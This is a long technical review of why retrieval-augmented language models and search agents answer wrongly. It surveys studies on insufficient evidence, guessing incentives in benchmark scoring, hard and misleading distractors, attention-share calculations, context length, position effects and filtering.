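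A model can search for a long time and still answer without enough evidence. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 runs of a search agent, a model that decides for itself what to search for and when to stop. The questions came from BRIGHT-PRO, the paper's set of 739 expert-level questions based on StackExchange posts. Experts divided each question into the points a good answer must cover and collected passages supporting each point.

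In one run, the user couldn't find the "Apply Force Torque" plugin in Gazebo Garden, a version of a robot simulator. The plugin is included, and the user only had to select it from a menu. The agent searched 13 times, about twice the average. It retrieved 24 different documents, including tutorials for an older version and pages about similar tools, but neither of the two that explained how to find the plugin. It then told the user that the plugin was not part of Garden and recommended writing code instead. The model that graded the answers gave this one the lowest score.

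Zhao and colleagues call this pattern "evidence deprivation", and write that when an agent finds no relevant passage, its answer is "invariably speculative". They give examples but don't count how often it occurred. Their prompt also encouraged the pattern, because they instructed the agent to base its answer only on the retrieved documents and to give a confidence score, but gave it no option to abstain. An agent with that option might have told the user that it could not find the plugin.

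A similar problem can occur when the agent has evidence for only part of a question. Another user asked what a value in a climate file meant and where to get data for a whole region. All seven of the agent's searches were about the value. It explained the value correctly, but for the regional data it recommended the one product it had already read about and missed the datasets designed for that purpose. The answer was fluent and had citations, which would make the gap hard for the user to notice.

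*DoGBench* (2026) cites a SeekBench finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs.

### Why models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the context may make a model more confident. They didn't test this, but later experiments offer some support. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. The extra passages raised the models' stated confidence, even when they had nothing to do with the question. But the passage containing the answer was always present, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens when the evidence is insufficient.

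Chandradevan and colleagues tested this more directly. When their search tool returned an empty list instead of irrelevant passages, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on Natural Questions rose from 15% to 86%, and Haiku 4.5's rate on HotpotQA rose from 41% to 72%. An empty list also suggests that the answer isn't there, so the absence of passages may not be the only reason for the increase. But when the tool returned the passages with a warning that they were unreliable, neither model's abstention rate rose by more than about five percentage points on either dataset. The visible passages seem to have strongly affected these two models. Across all the models, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

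Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, abstained less than 5% of the time even when the tool replaced the passages with a message that it had found no reliable results. They apparently answered from memory whether or not they had any passages.

Parametric knowledge is therefore another reason models answer early. The experiment with the deleted articles measures how often this knowledge leads to the right answer, since the models had no other source. There is less evidence about how often it leads to a wrong answer, because a false memory, a guess and a misread passage can all produce the same one.

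The way tests are usually scored may also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Exact match scoring has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues note that models with retrieval also have this incentive to guess whenever a search fails to settle the question.

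A penalty would change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, guessing has a positive expected score only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

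The calculation is certain and the survey of tests is factual, but the claim that this scoring causes models to guess is a conjecture, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether their behaviour changed. Search-R1 fits their account, since its training never rewarded "unknown" and it never abstained when the evidence was missing. But it differs from the other models in too many ways to isolate the cause.

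Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with their reference answers. Its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to zero on MuSiQue and from 9.2% to zero on HotpotQA, while wrong answers rose by 9 and 12 percentage points respectively. They then repeated the training but changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 of the questions, all with insufficient context. The model still abstained only about 2% of the time, less than before any training. This shows that training on answers can remove a model's tendency to abstain, although this model was trained to imitate examples rather than to earn a score.

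### Wrong answers that more evidence would not prevent

Some wrong answers have causes other than missing evidence. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to search, using rewards based on its final answers. They tested it on 500 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Another model, given the reference answer, judged whether the retrieved documents and the reasoning so far were enough to derive it.

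| Evidence when the model stopped | Answer | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | right | 245 | 93 |
| Sufficient | wrong | 114 | 127 |
| Insufficient | right | 16 | 0 |
| Insufficient | wrong | 125 | 280 |

The model had sufficient evidence for 48% of its wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31% on MuSiQue. (The paper's text swaps these percentages.) The model was almost never right without sufficient evidence, unlike the larger models in Joren and colleagues' study. One likely reason is its smaller memory. Another is that the judge could count the model's own reasoning as evidence, so a correctly recalled fact might have made the evidence sufficient.

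He and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. Their overall shares match the 2WikiMultiHopQA results. In 30% of cases, the model relied on a passage about the wrong person or thing and stopped searching. Asked where the founder of Leister Technologies was born, it gave the birthplace of Louis Leitz, who founded a different company. In another 22%, it stopped with only part of the information it needed. Better searches could have helped in both cases.

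The other 48% of wrong answers came from misusing sufficient evidence. Sometimes the model's reasoning contradicted the evidence. For example, it named the emperor Tiberius as a Roman senator's father-in-law, although he was the wife's grandfather. In other cases it drew the wrong conclusion from the right facts, as when it found birth years of 1936 and 1923 for two film directors and picked the one born in 1936 as the older. In about 6% of cases, the reasoning was correct but the final answer didn't match it.

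By a rough calculation, better searching could raise the model's accuracy from 52% to 68% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 19% to 42% on MuSiQue. This assumes that the model would always find sufficient evidence and use it as well as it did on the questions where it already had enough. These estimates are probably too high, because the questions with missing evidence are likely to be harder.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind. On the 63 contexts that experts labelled sufficient in Joren and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers 14% of the time, GPT-4o 13% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3%. Claude also abstained on 11% of these questions, even though the context contained the answer.

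## How irrelevant and misleading passages harm reasoning

A system that has found sufficient evidence can still answer wrongly because of other text in its context. The harm depends largely on the kind of text. Random text on other subjects usually does the least harm. Hard distractors, which are on the question's topic, tend to do more, and passages that support a wrong answer can do even more.

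### An early test with school mathematics

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems that models could solve. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The right answer is $48. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model used the 10 months as the time between Maria's soap purchases and answered $960. With another, it answered $96 without using the number 10.

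When prompted to reason step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Codex solved every tested version of only six of the 100 problems, though this is a strict standard because each problem had about 40 versions.

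Shi and colleagues chose problems that the models could already solve, so any change of wording would probably have lowered the scores a little. But that doesn't explain why sentences on the same topic did more harm. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later built arithmetic problems with precisely controlled irrelevant information. This information affected both the steps that models chose and the accuracy of their calculations.

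### Random text and hard distractors

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, includes three sets of RAG questions (MuSiQue, MultihopRAG and SealQA) and three sets of reasoning problems (competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a mixture of hard puzzles). Each model received every problem in four conditions: in its usual form, with a random document, with a random chatbot conversation, and with a hard distractor made for that problem. The table gives the MuSiQue scores in percent.

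| Model | Clean | Random document | Random conversation | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |

The random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points, and the hard distractor lowered it by 50. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 13 points with hard distractors, hardly more than with random documents. On competition mathematics, hard distractors hurt DeepSeek-R1 more, lowering its score from 76.0% to 41.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 87.7% to 83.2%. A model that resists distractors on one kind of task may therefore be hurt by them on another.

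A language model wrote the hard distractors after seeing each question, and Lee and colleagues removed any that helped to solve it. Text written to resemble a question may be more confusing than anything a search engine would find, so the 50-point drop is a poor guide to how much ordinary retrieval harms reasoning.

The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" depends on the type of average used. It is the fall in a small model's harmonic mean over all 11 sets of tasks, which one very low score can pull down sharply. The model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by about 45%.

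Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each distractor resembled its question. As the similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so input length doesn't explain the pattern. The models probably used the extra reasoning to examine text that looked relevant. These results don't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because a confusing distractor could cause both.

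As Lee and colleagues added hard distractors, up to ten, the models' uncertainty about each next word also rose. In the experiment described in the previous section, Liu and colleagues found that unhelpful passages raised models' stated confidence. The two results are compatible, since a model's stated confidence can rise while its word probabilities become less certain. Together, they suggest that a system shouldn't rely on stated confidence to detect confusion.

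Lee and colleagues then gave the models tools, including a retriever and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. These agents did better than the same models without tools when the input was clean, but worse when it contained any of the three kinds of irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents trusted tool results too readily, carried mistaken partial conclusions into later steps, and made further tool calls based on the irrelevant text. They didn't test these explanations separately, but all three would matter in multi-round RAG.

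Prompts meant to help models find information in long texts rarely improved scores, and training on worked examples usually lowered them. Reinforcement learning generally did better, especially when it also rewarded models for identifying useful information in their reasoning. Even so, the best method in this experiment raised Qwen3-4B's score on MuSiQue with hard distractors only from 17.5% to 22.4%.

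### How distractors compete for attention

When a small Qwen model answered simple arithmetic questions wrongly, it had given more *attention* to the distractors than when it answered correctly. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it produces each new token. Many units called heads do this in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token j a score z(j), which measures how well that token matches the current position. It then turns the scores into weights:

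weight of token j = e^z(j) / (the sum of e^z over all tokens).

The weights add up to 1, so if some tokens gain weight, others must lose it. Because the weights grow exponentially with the scores, a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses this mechanism to explain what happens when hard distractors replace text that is less distracting. Each input had a *gold passage*, which contains the answer, and enough other text to reach a fixed length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25 retrieved for the question but that did not contain the answer. The remaining text was either random Wikipedia passages or repeated filler about green grass and a blue sky. Gao and colleagues varied the proportion of hard distractors from 0 to 100% while keeping the length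 the same.

Their calculation treats all tokens of one kind as having the same score. The symbols are:

- G, D and O are the numbers of tokens in the gold passage, the distractors and all other text, such as the question.
- p is the proportion of the distractor tokens that belong to hard distractors. The rest belong to easy ones.
- z is the score of a gold token.
- Δeasy, Δhard and Δother are the amounts by which the scores of easy distractors, hard distractors and other text fall below z.

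The gold passage adds G × e^z to the sum of exponentials. The easy distractors add (1 − p) × D × e^(z − Δeasy), the hard ones add p × D × e^(z − Δhard), and the other text adds O × e^(z − Δother). Dividing the gold passage's part by the total, and then dividing top and bottom by G × e^z, gives its share of the attention:

share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where

a = (D/G) × e^(−Δeasy), b = (D/G) × e^(−Δhard) and c = (O/G) × e^(−Δother).

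Here a is the weight that the distractors would have, compared with the gold passage, if they were all easy, and b is their weight if they were all hard. The weight of the other text is c. (Gao and colleagues leave G out of the three definitions, which makes no difference to the ratio b/a.)

The denominator equals 1 + a + c + p(b − a). Hard distractors have higher scores than easy ones, so b is larger than a, and the denominator grows linearly with p. The same increase reduces the share less when the denominator is already large. Going from 1 to 2 halves the share, but going from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 9%. The slope of the curve is −(b − a) / (1 + a + c + p(b − a))², which is steepest at p = 0.

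In a context so long that a is much larger than 1 + c, the share as a fraction of its starting value is approximately

1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1)).

If hard distractors score four points higher than easy ones, then b/a = e^4, or about 54.6. At p = 0.1, the result is 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 53.6), or about 16% of the starting share. At p = 1, it is 1/54.6, or about 2%.

The table compares these predictions with the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, using 128,000 tokens of context and repeated filler as the easy text.

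| Hard distractors | Predicted attention on the gold passage, relative to the start | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 65% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 27% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 16% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 9% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 4% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 2% | 62.0% |

Accuracy fell by 25 points in total, and 58% of that loss came with the first 10% of hard distractors. If every hard distractor did equal harm, only 10% of the loss would have come with the first 10%. (The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but that model's results give 63%.) For Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger model, half the loss came with the first 10%.

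Gao and colleagues checked the assumption about scores in the few attention heads that do most to find relevant text. In Llama 3.1 8B, easy distractors scored 7 to 10 points below the gold passage, and hard ones scored 2 to 3 points below it. The average gap between easy and hard distractors was 5.83, which gives a hard-distractor token about 340 times the weight of an easy one. With the midpoint of each range, a gold passage of 125 tokens and no other text, the full formula shows the share falling to about 13% of its starting value at p = 0.1 and 1.4% at p = 1. The worked example is reasonably close to these results.

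### What an attention share does not establish

The calculation matches the general shape of the accuracy curve, but predicted attention falls much faster than accuracy. With only hard distractors, the predicted share of attention falls by 98%, yet the model still answered 62% of questions correctly. The formula doesn't specify how much attention a passage must receive for the model to use it, so it can't predict how many answers will be wrong.

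Giving the gold passage a larger share of attention may not help, either. Gao and colleagues divided all the attention scores by 0.9, which widens the differences between them and should favour the gold passage, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained with the original scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gold passage's share. Attention to a distractor also doesn't show that the model believes it, since, as Lee and colleagues note, the model may attend to it in order to identify and reject it.

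In a 128,000-token context, "the first drop" of ten percent is about 100 passages. In a 4,000-token context, it is about three passages, and these did no measurable harm to Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy was 89.0% without them and 89.5% with them. In an ordinary RAG system, all the passages come from searches for the question, so hard distractors may make up most of the context from the start. Accuracy then changes little with the proportion of hard distractors, and removing some of them helps mainly by shortening the context.

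In some of Gao and colleagues' results, random passages also did as much harm as hard distractors. On HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90.0% with repeated filler, 69.0% with random Wikipedia passages and 69.0% with hard distractors. On Natural Questions, the same model scored 91.5% with either filler or random passages. Any real text around the relevant facts may do more harm on multi-hop questions, such as those in HotpotQA, because the model has to connect separate facts.

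### Passages that support a wrong answer

A *misleading passage* supports a wrong answer, whereas a hard distractor may only lack the right one. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied misleading passages in *Worse than Zero-shot?* using RAGuard, a set of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated each claim, and about half were true. For evidence, the researchers collected 16,331 Reddit posts using searches based on the claims.

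They labelled the posts by giving GPT-4 a claim with one post and asking for a verdict. They called the post supporting if the verdict was correct, misleading if it was wrong, and unrelated if GPT-4 classed the post as irrelevant. About 16% of the posts were supporting, 11% misleading and 73% unrelated. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
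|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |

All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none, although the prompts warned that the posts might be unrelated or wrong. With misleading posts, every model did worse than guessing.

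The last column probably exaggerates the harm, because Zeng and colleagues chose posts that had accompanied wrong verdicts from GPT-4. GPT-4 might have misjudged some of the claims without any post, so this condition may also contain unusually hard claims. The results for retrieved posts don't have this problem. But Reddit is a poor source for checking political claims, and a system that searched official records or news archives might well have done better with retrieval than without it.

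Retrieving more posts increased the risk of finding a misleading one. Searches found a misleading post for 21.3% of claims when they returned one post and for 44.8% when they returned five. With five posts, DeepSeek-R1 lost another nine points of accuracy, while GPT-4o gained about one.

Zeng and colleagues also tried Corrective RAG, which scores the retrieved documents and searches the web if they seem poor. It searched the web in 70.1% of cases. Built on Llama 2, it scored 37.2%, compared with 50.6% for Llama 2 with no documents. Zeng and colleagues blame the extra web pages for adding more noise, but they give no score for Llama 2 with the same posts and no web search, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the web search.

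### True statements about the wrong thing, and false ones about the right thing

A passage can be misleading without being false. In the *Parasite* example, the article about the 1982 film is accurate, but it leads to the wrong director. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) compares passages like this with false ones. Its 959 multiple-choice questions each include an option for insufficient information. One question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The correct context gives the 2015 figure, the out-of-scope context gives the 2016 figure, correctly labelled, and the false context presents the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. The out-of-scope and false contexts therefore point to the same wrong answer.

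Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. To measure the effect of the context, they used only questions that a model had answered correctly without context. The table gives the share of those questions on which the models switched to the wrong answer that the context supported. The last two columns also exclude the very few questions that a model answered incorrectly when given only the correct context.

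| Misleading context | On its own | After the correct context | Before the correct context |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| False | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

OLMo 2 accounts for much of the 29.3%. It switched its answer on 72.8% of questions, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. When Wang and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in three different orders, the average rates fell to about 18% for out-of-scope contexts and 58% for false ones.

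These results suggest that retrieval order matters in the *Parasite* example. If a system finds the article about the 1982 film before Bong's biography, the article may well mislead it. Once the context contains the correct facts, a true passage about another film should do much less harm. Real passages are harder to handle, though, because each context here was a single claim that explicitly stated its year, place or subject.

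The models often missed the mismatch even when it was explicit. In a separate task, they recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope contexts as not applying to the question. Even for contexts they had judged correctly, they chose the wrong answer that the context supported 20.3% of the time, so recognising that a passage is irrelevant doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it.

False contexts did much more damage when they came before the correct one. A simple multi-round system places earlier search results first, so a false passage from the first search might keep influencing the answer after the system has found a correct one. However, Wang and colleagues tested only pairs of short contexts, and they put both after the question. The first context was therefore also closer to the question, so either its order or its closeness could explain the result.

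They also told the models to use only applicable context and to abstain if it was missing or contradictory. With an out-of-scope context alone, the share of supported wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained on 77.9% of the questions. The instruction required them to abstain in this case, so the abstentions are not in themselves a fault. When the models had only the correct context, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% and brought no benefit.

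### Can random documents help?

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini et al., 2024) reported that adding random documents to a model's input could improve its answers. With four retrieved documents, the gain was up to seven percentage points, or 35% in relative terms. Random text from Wikipedia and Reddit had similar effects, and the researchers also tested sentences made of random words.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated these experiments and got similar results with the original setup. Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions from Natural Questions correctly when given only the gold passage. Adding one random document lowered this to 48.8%, but adding 14 raised it to 58.7%. Accuracy rose only when the gold passage was next to the question. With the gold passage farthest from the question, 14 random documents lowered accuracy to 35.5%.

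Hard distractors lowered accuracy in every position. A single one, placed before a gold passage that was next to the question, lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%. The attention account doesn't easily explain such a large effect. If a hard distractor scores 2.5 points below a gold passage of the same length, as in Gao and colleagues' measurements on a newer Llama model, it should get only about 8% as much attention (e^−2.5).

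The original setup was unusual. The prompt instructed the model to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain the answer. The software cut off every output after 15 tokens and gave chat models the text without the formatting used in their training. Mazuryk and colleagues used the proper formatting, allowed 100 tokens and removed the instructions about length and "NO-RES". The table gives accuracy in percent with the gold passage alone and with 14 random documents added.

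| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Llama 3's large gain under the original prompt arose because, with the gold passage alone, it often wrote a blank line for someone to fill in instead of an answer. It did this less often when the prompt contained more documents. With the revised prompt, random documents no longer helped any of the models and did little harm.

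Random documents still helped slightly in one case. When Mazuryk and colleagues used a different revised prompt, which told models to say so if they were unsure, adding 14 random documents raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.4%. They tested the revised prompts only with the gold passage present, whereas Cuconasu and colleagues' largest reported gain came from adding random documents to real search results, which often lack the answer. No one has shown that better prompts remove that gain. Still, the known faults in the original setup are a more likely explanation than any general benefit from random text.

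### How newer models cope

Some newer models resist distractors well. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, had doctoral students write difficult questions based on recent theoretical papers. For each question, the students also chose relevant documents that explained the ideas needed for the answer, and distractors on the same topic that did not explain them. No document gave the answer itself. The table gives the scores, in percent, of some of the 14 models tested.

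| Model | No documents | Relevant documents | Relevant documents and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

On average, the distractors more than cancelled the benefit of the relevant documents. But they had almost no effect on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, while Gemini 3 Pro lost nearly 15 points. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Flash in both conditions without distractors, so greater ability evidently doesn't ensure resistance to them.

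These distractors are more realistic than those in NoisyBench, because people chose them from the academic literature. However, Ying and colleagues cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters to fit models with limited context. This may have removed some of the evidence, so distraction may not explain all of the losses.

Training can also reduce the problem. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose scores on factual questions fell by a relative 30–40% when its developers added documents that did not contain the answer. After they trained it on questions with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. The test may have encouraged the model to trust the documents, because the prompt began with four sample questions whose documents did contain the answers.

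The closest evidence for Claude Opus 5.5 is the experiment with deleted Wikipedia articles described earlier. But Chandradevan and colleagues removed the supporting evidence and left the unhelpful passages, so their results don't show how often a distractor would lead Opus 5.5 away from an answer that its context supported.

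## Why long inputs are harder, and what shortening them achieves

Extra passages make an input both longer and noisier, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure the effect of length alone. They found large losses in accuracy in two small models, and much smaller losses in most of their tests of larger models.

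### Lengthening an input without adding information

Du and colleagues split each problem into the evidence needed to solve it and the question, and put filler between the two. The tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, solving school mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and writing short programs. The first filler was essays by Paul Graham. In a separate test, the models had to copy out the evidence and question, and only exact copies counted.

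Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the exam problems perfectly with or without 30,000 tokens of essays, but the essays lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral 7B copied 99% of the variable problems at that length, yet its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%. So a model can find the evidence in a long input and still fail to use it. However, Mistral's rate of perfect copies on the exam problems fell by 29 points, so some of its errors there may come from failing to find the evidence.

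The losses of 13.9% to 85% that the paper highlights are in percentage points and come from these two small models with essays as filler. Some losses in the same results were smaller, such as 5.4 points for Llama on school mathematics with 7,500 tokens of essays.

Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues also ran three tests with less distraction. In the first, they replaced the essays with blank spaces. In the second, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. In the third, they put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. The table gives Llama's losses in percentage points with 30,000 tokens of filler.

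| Task | Essays | Spaces | Masked filler | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| School mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Exam questions | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Writing programs | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

When the filler was masked, the model attended to the same text as in the short version, and only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. Removing that distance reduced the loss on two tasks but made little difference on the other two. Neither test isolates length completely, because the first keeps the distance and the second keeps the visible spaces. Du and colleagues do not report a test with masked filler placed before the evidence, which would have removed both.

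Three larger commercial models were tested using only spaces as padding. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. Claude lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, scoring 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the required format.

### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The model first copies out the relevant parts of the long input. It then receives a new, shorter prompt containing only the copied text and the question.

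This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the input contained 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler, so a small part of the gain probably comes from the extra step rather than the shorter input.

GPT-4o gained less. On two sets of questions from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, its largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. On the same set, it gained 2 points even at 4,000 tokens. RULER surrounds the evidence with other documents, so reciting both shortens the input and removes possible distractors, and these scores don't show which matters more.

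Reciting works only if the model copies the evidence well, since it can't recover anything it leaves out. Du and colleagues omitted the small models' RULER results because failing to find the evidence made those models do worse than answering directly.

### Does the middle of the input still get lost?

How well a model uses evidence can also depend on where the evidence appears in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer and 56.1% with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than with no passages.

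This effect is much weaker in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better when the evidence was at either end, and accuracy varied less with position in models that reasoned at length before answering. Some of the improvement may be because the new test was easier, since its other documents were random, whereas Liu and colleagues used hard distractors.

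Position can still matter a lot when the task itself is in the middle of the input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among other problems with worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved every problem at the end of the input but only 68% of those in the middle. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, the difference was at most 4 percentage points. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four models scored at least 16 points lower in the middle than at the end.

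These results are weaker evidence about RAG than about finding instructions in a long text. In an earlier set of five models, when the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. A RAG system normally puts the user's question in a fixed place, where the model can easily identify it.

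Hard distractors may also make position matter less in ordinary retrieval. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that position has only a marginal effect in that setting, because distractors occupy the favourable positions too.

### Does filtering help by removing distractors or by shortening the input?

A filter that removes distractors also shortens the input. Gao and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing a filter that removed only hard distractors with one that removed only random passages. Both started with about 131,000 tokens and removed roughly 20,000 at a time. The table gives the share of distractors that were hard.

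| Input length in tokens | Removing hard distractors | Removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

Once the filters had cut the input to 47,000 tokens, the first had removed about four-fifths of the hard distractors and the second had removed none. Yet accuracy had risen by almost the same amount with both, for two small models on four sets of questions, so most of the gain must have come from the shorter input. The first filter did better only below 47,000 tokens. By the end, it had left about 800 tokens of hard distractors, or roughly six passages.

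In another test, Gao and colleagues removed both kinds of distractor in proportion, so that the share of hard distractors stayed at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the input became shorter, and the results were similar at all three shares.

They attribute most of the harm to the first few hard distractors, as in their experiment in the previous section. Reducing the share from 80% to 44% leaves far more than a few, so it changes little. But their attention calculation doesn't explain why removing random passages helped so much. If those passages attract little attention, removing them should hardly matter. Length seems to do some harm that the calculation leaves out, which would fit Du and colleagues' results.

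Gao and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep hard distractors out of the context than to filter them later. That advice applies mainly to very long inputs, because a good filter is more likely to remove nearly all the distractors when there are only 10 or 20 passages.

### What a system can keep between rounds

A multi-round system can limit the length of its context by choosing what to carry into the next round.

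| What it keeps | What goes in | What comes out | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | Every search result | The same text | Nothing at first, but the context grows until it reaches a limit |
| Selected sentences | New passages and the question | Sentences that seem relevant | Surrounding details, such as who "he" refers to |
| A running summary | The whole context, including any earlier summary | A short account of progress, usually with the latest results | Exact wording, sources and minor details |
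| An evidence pool | New passages and the current query | Short facts added to a growing collection | Facts about people or things not yet linked to the question |

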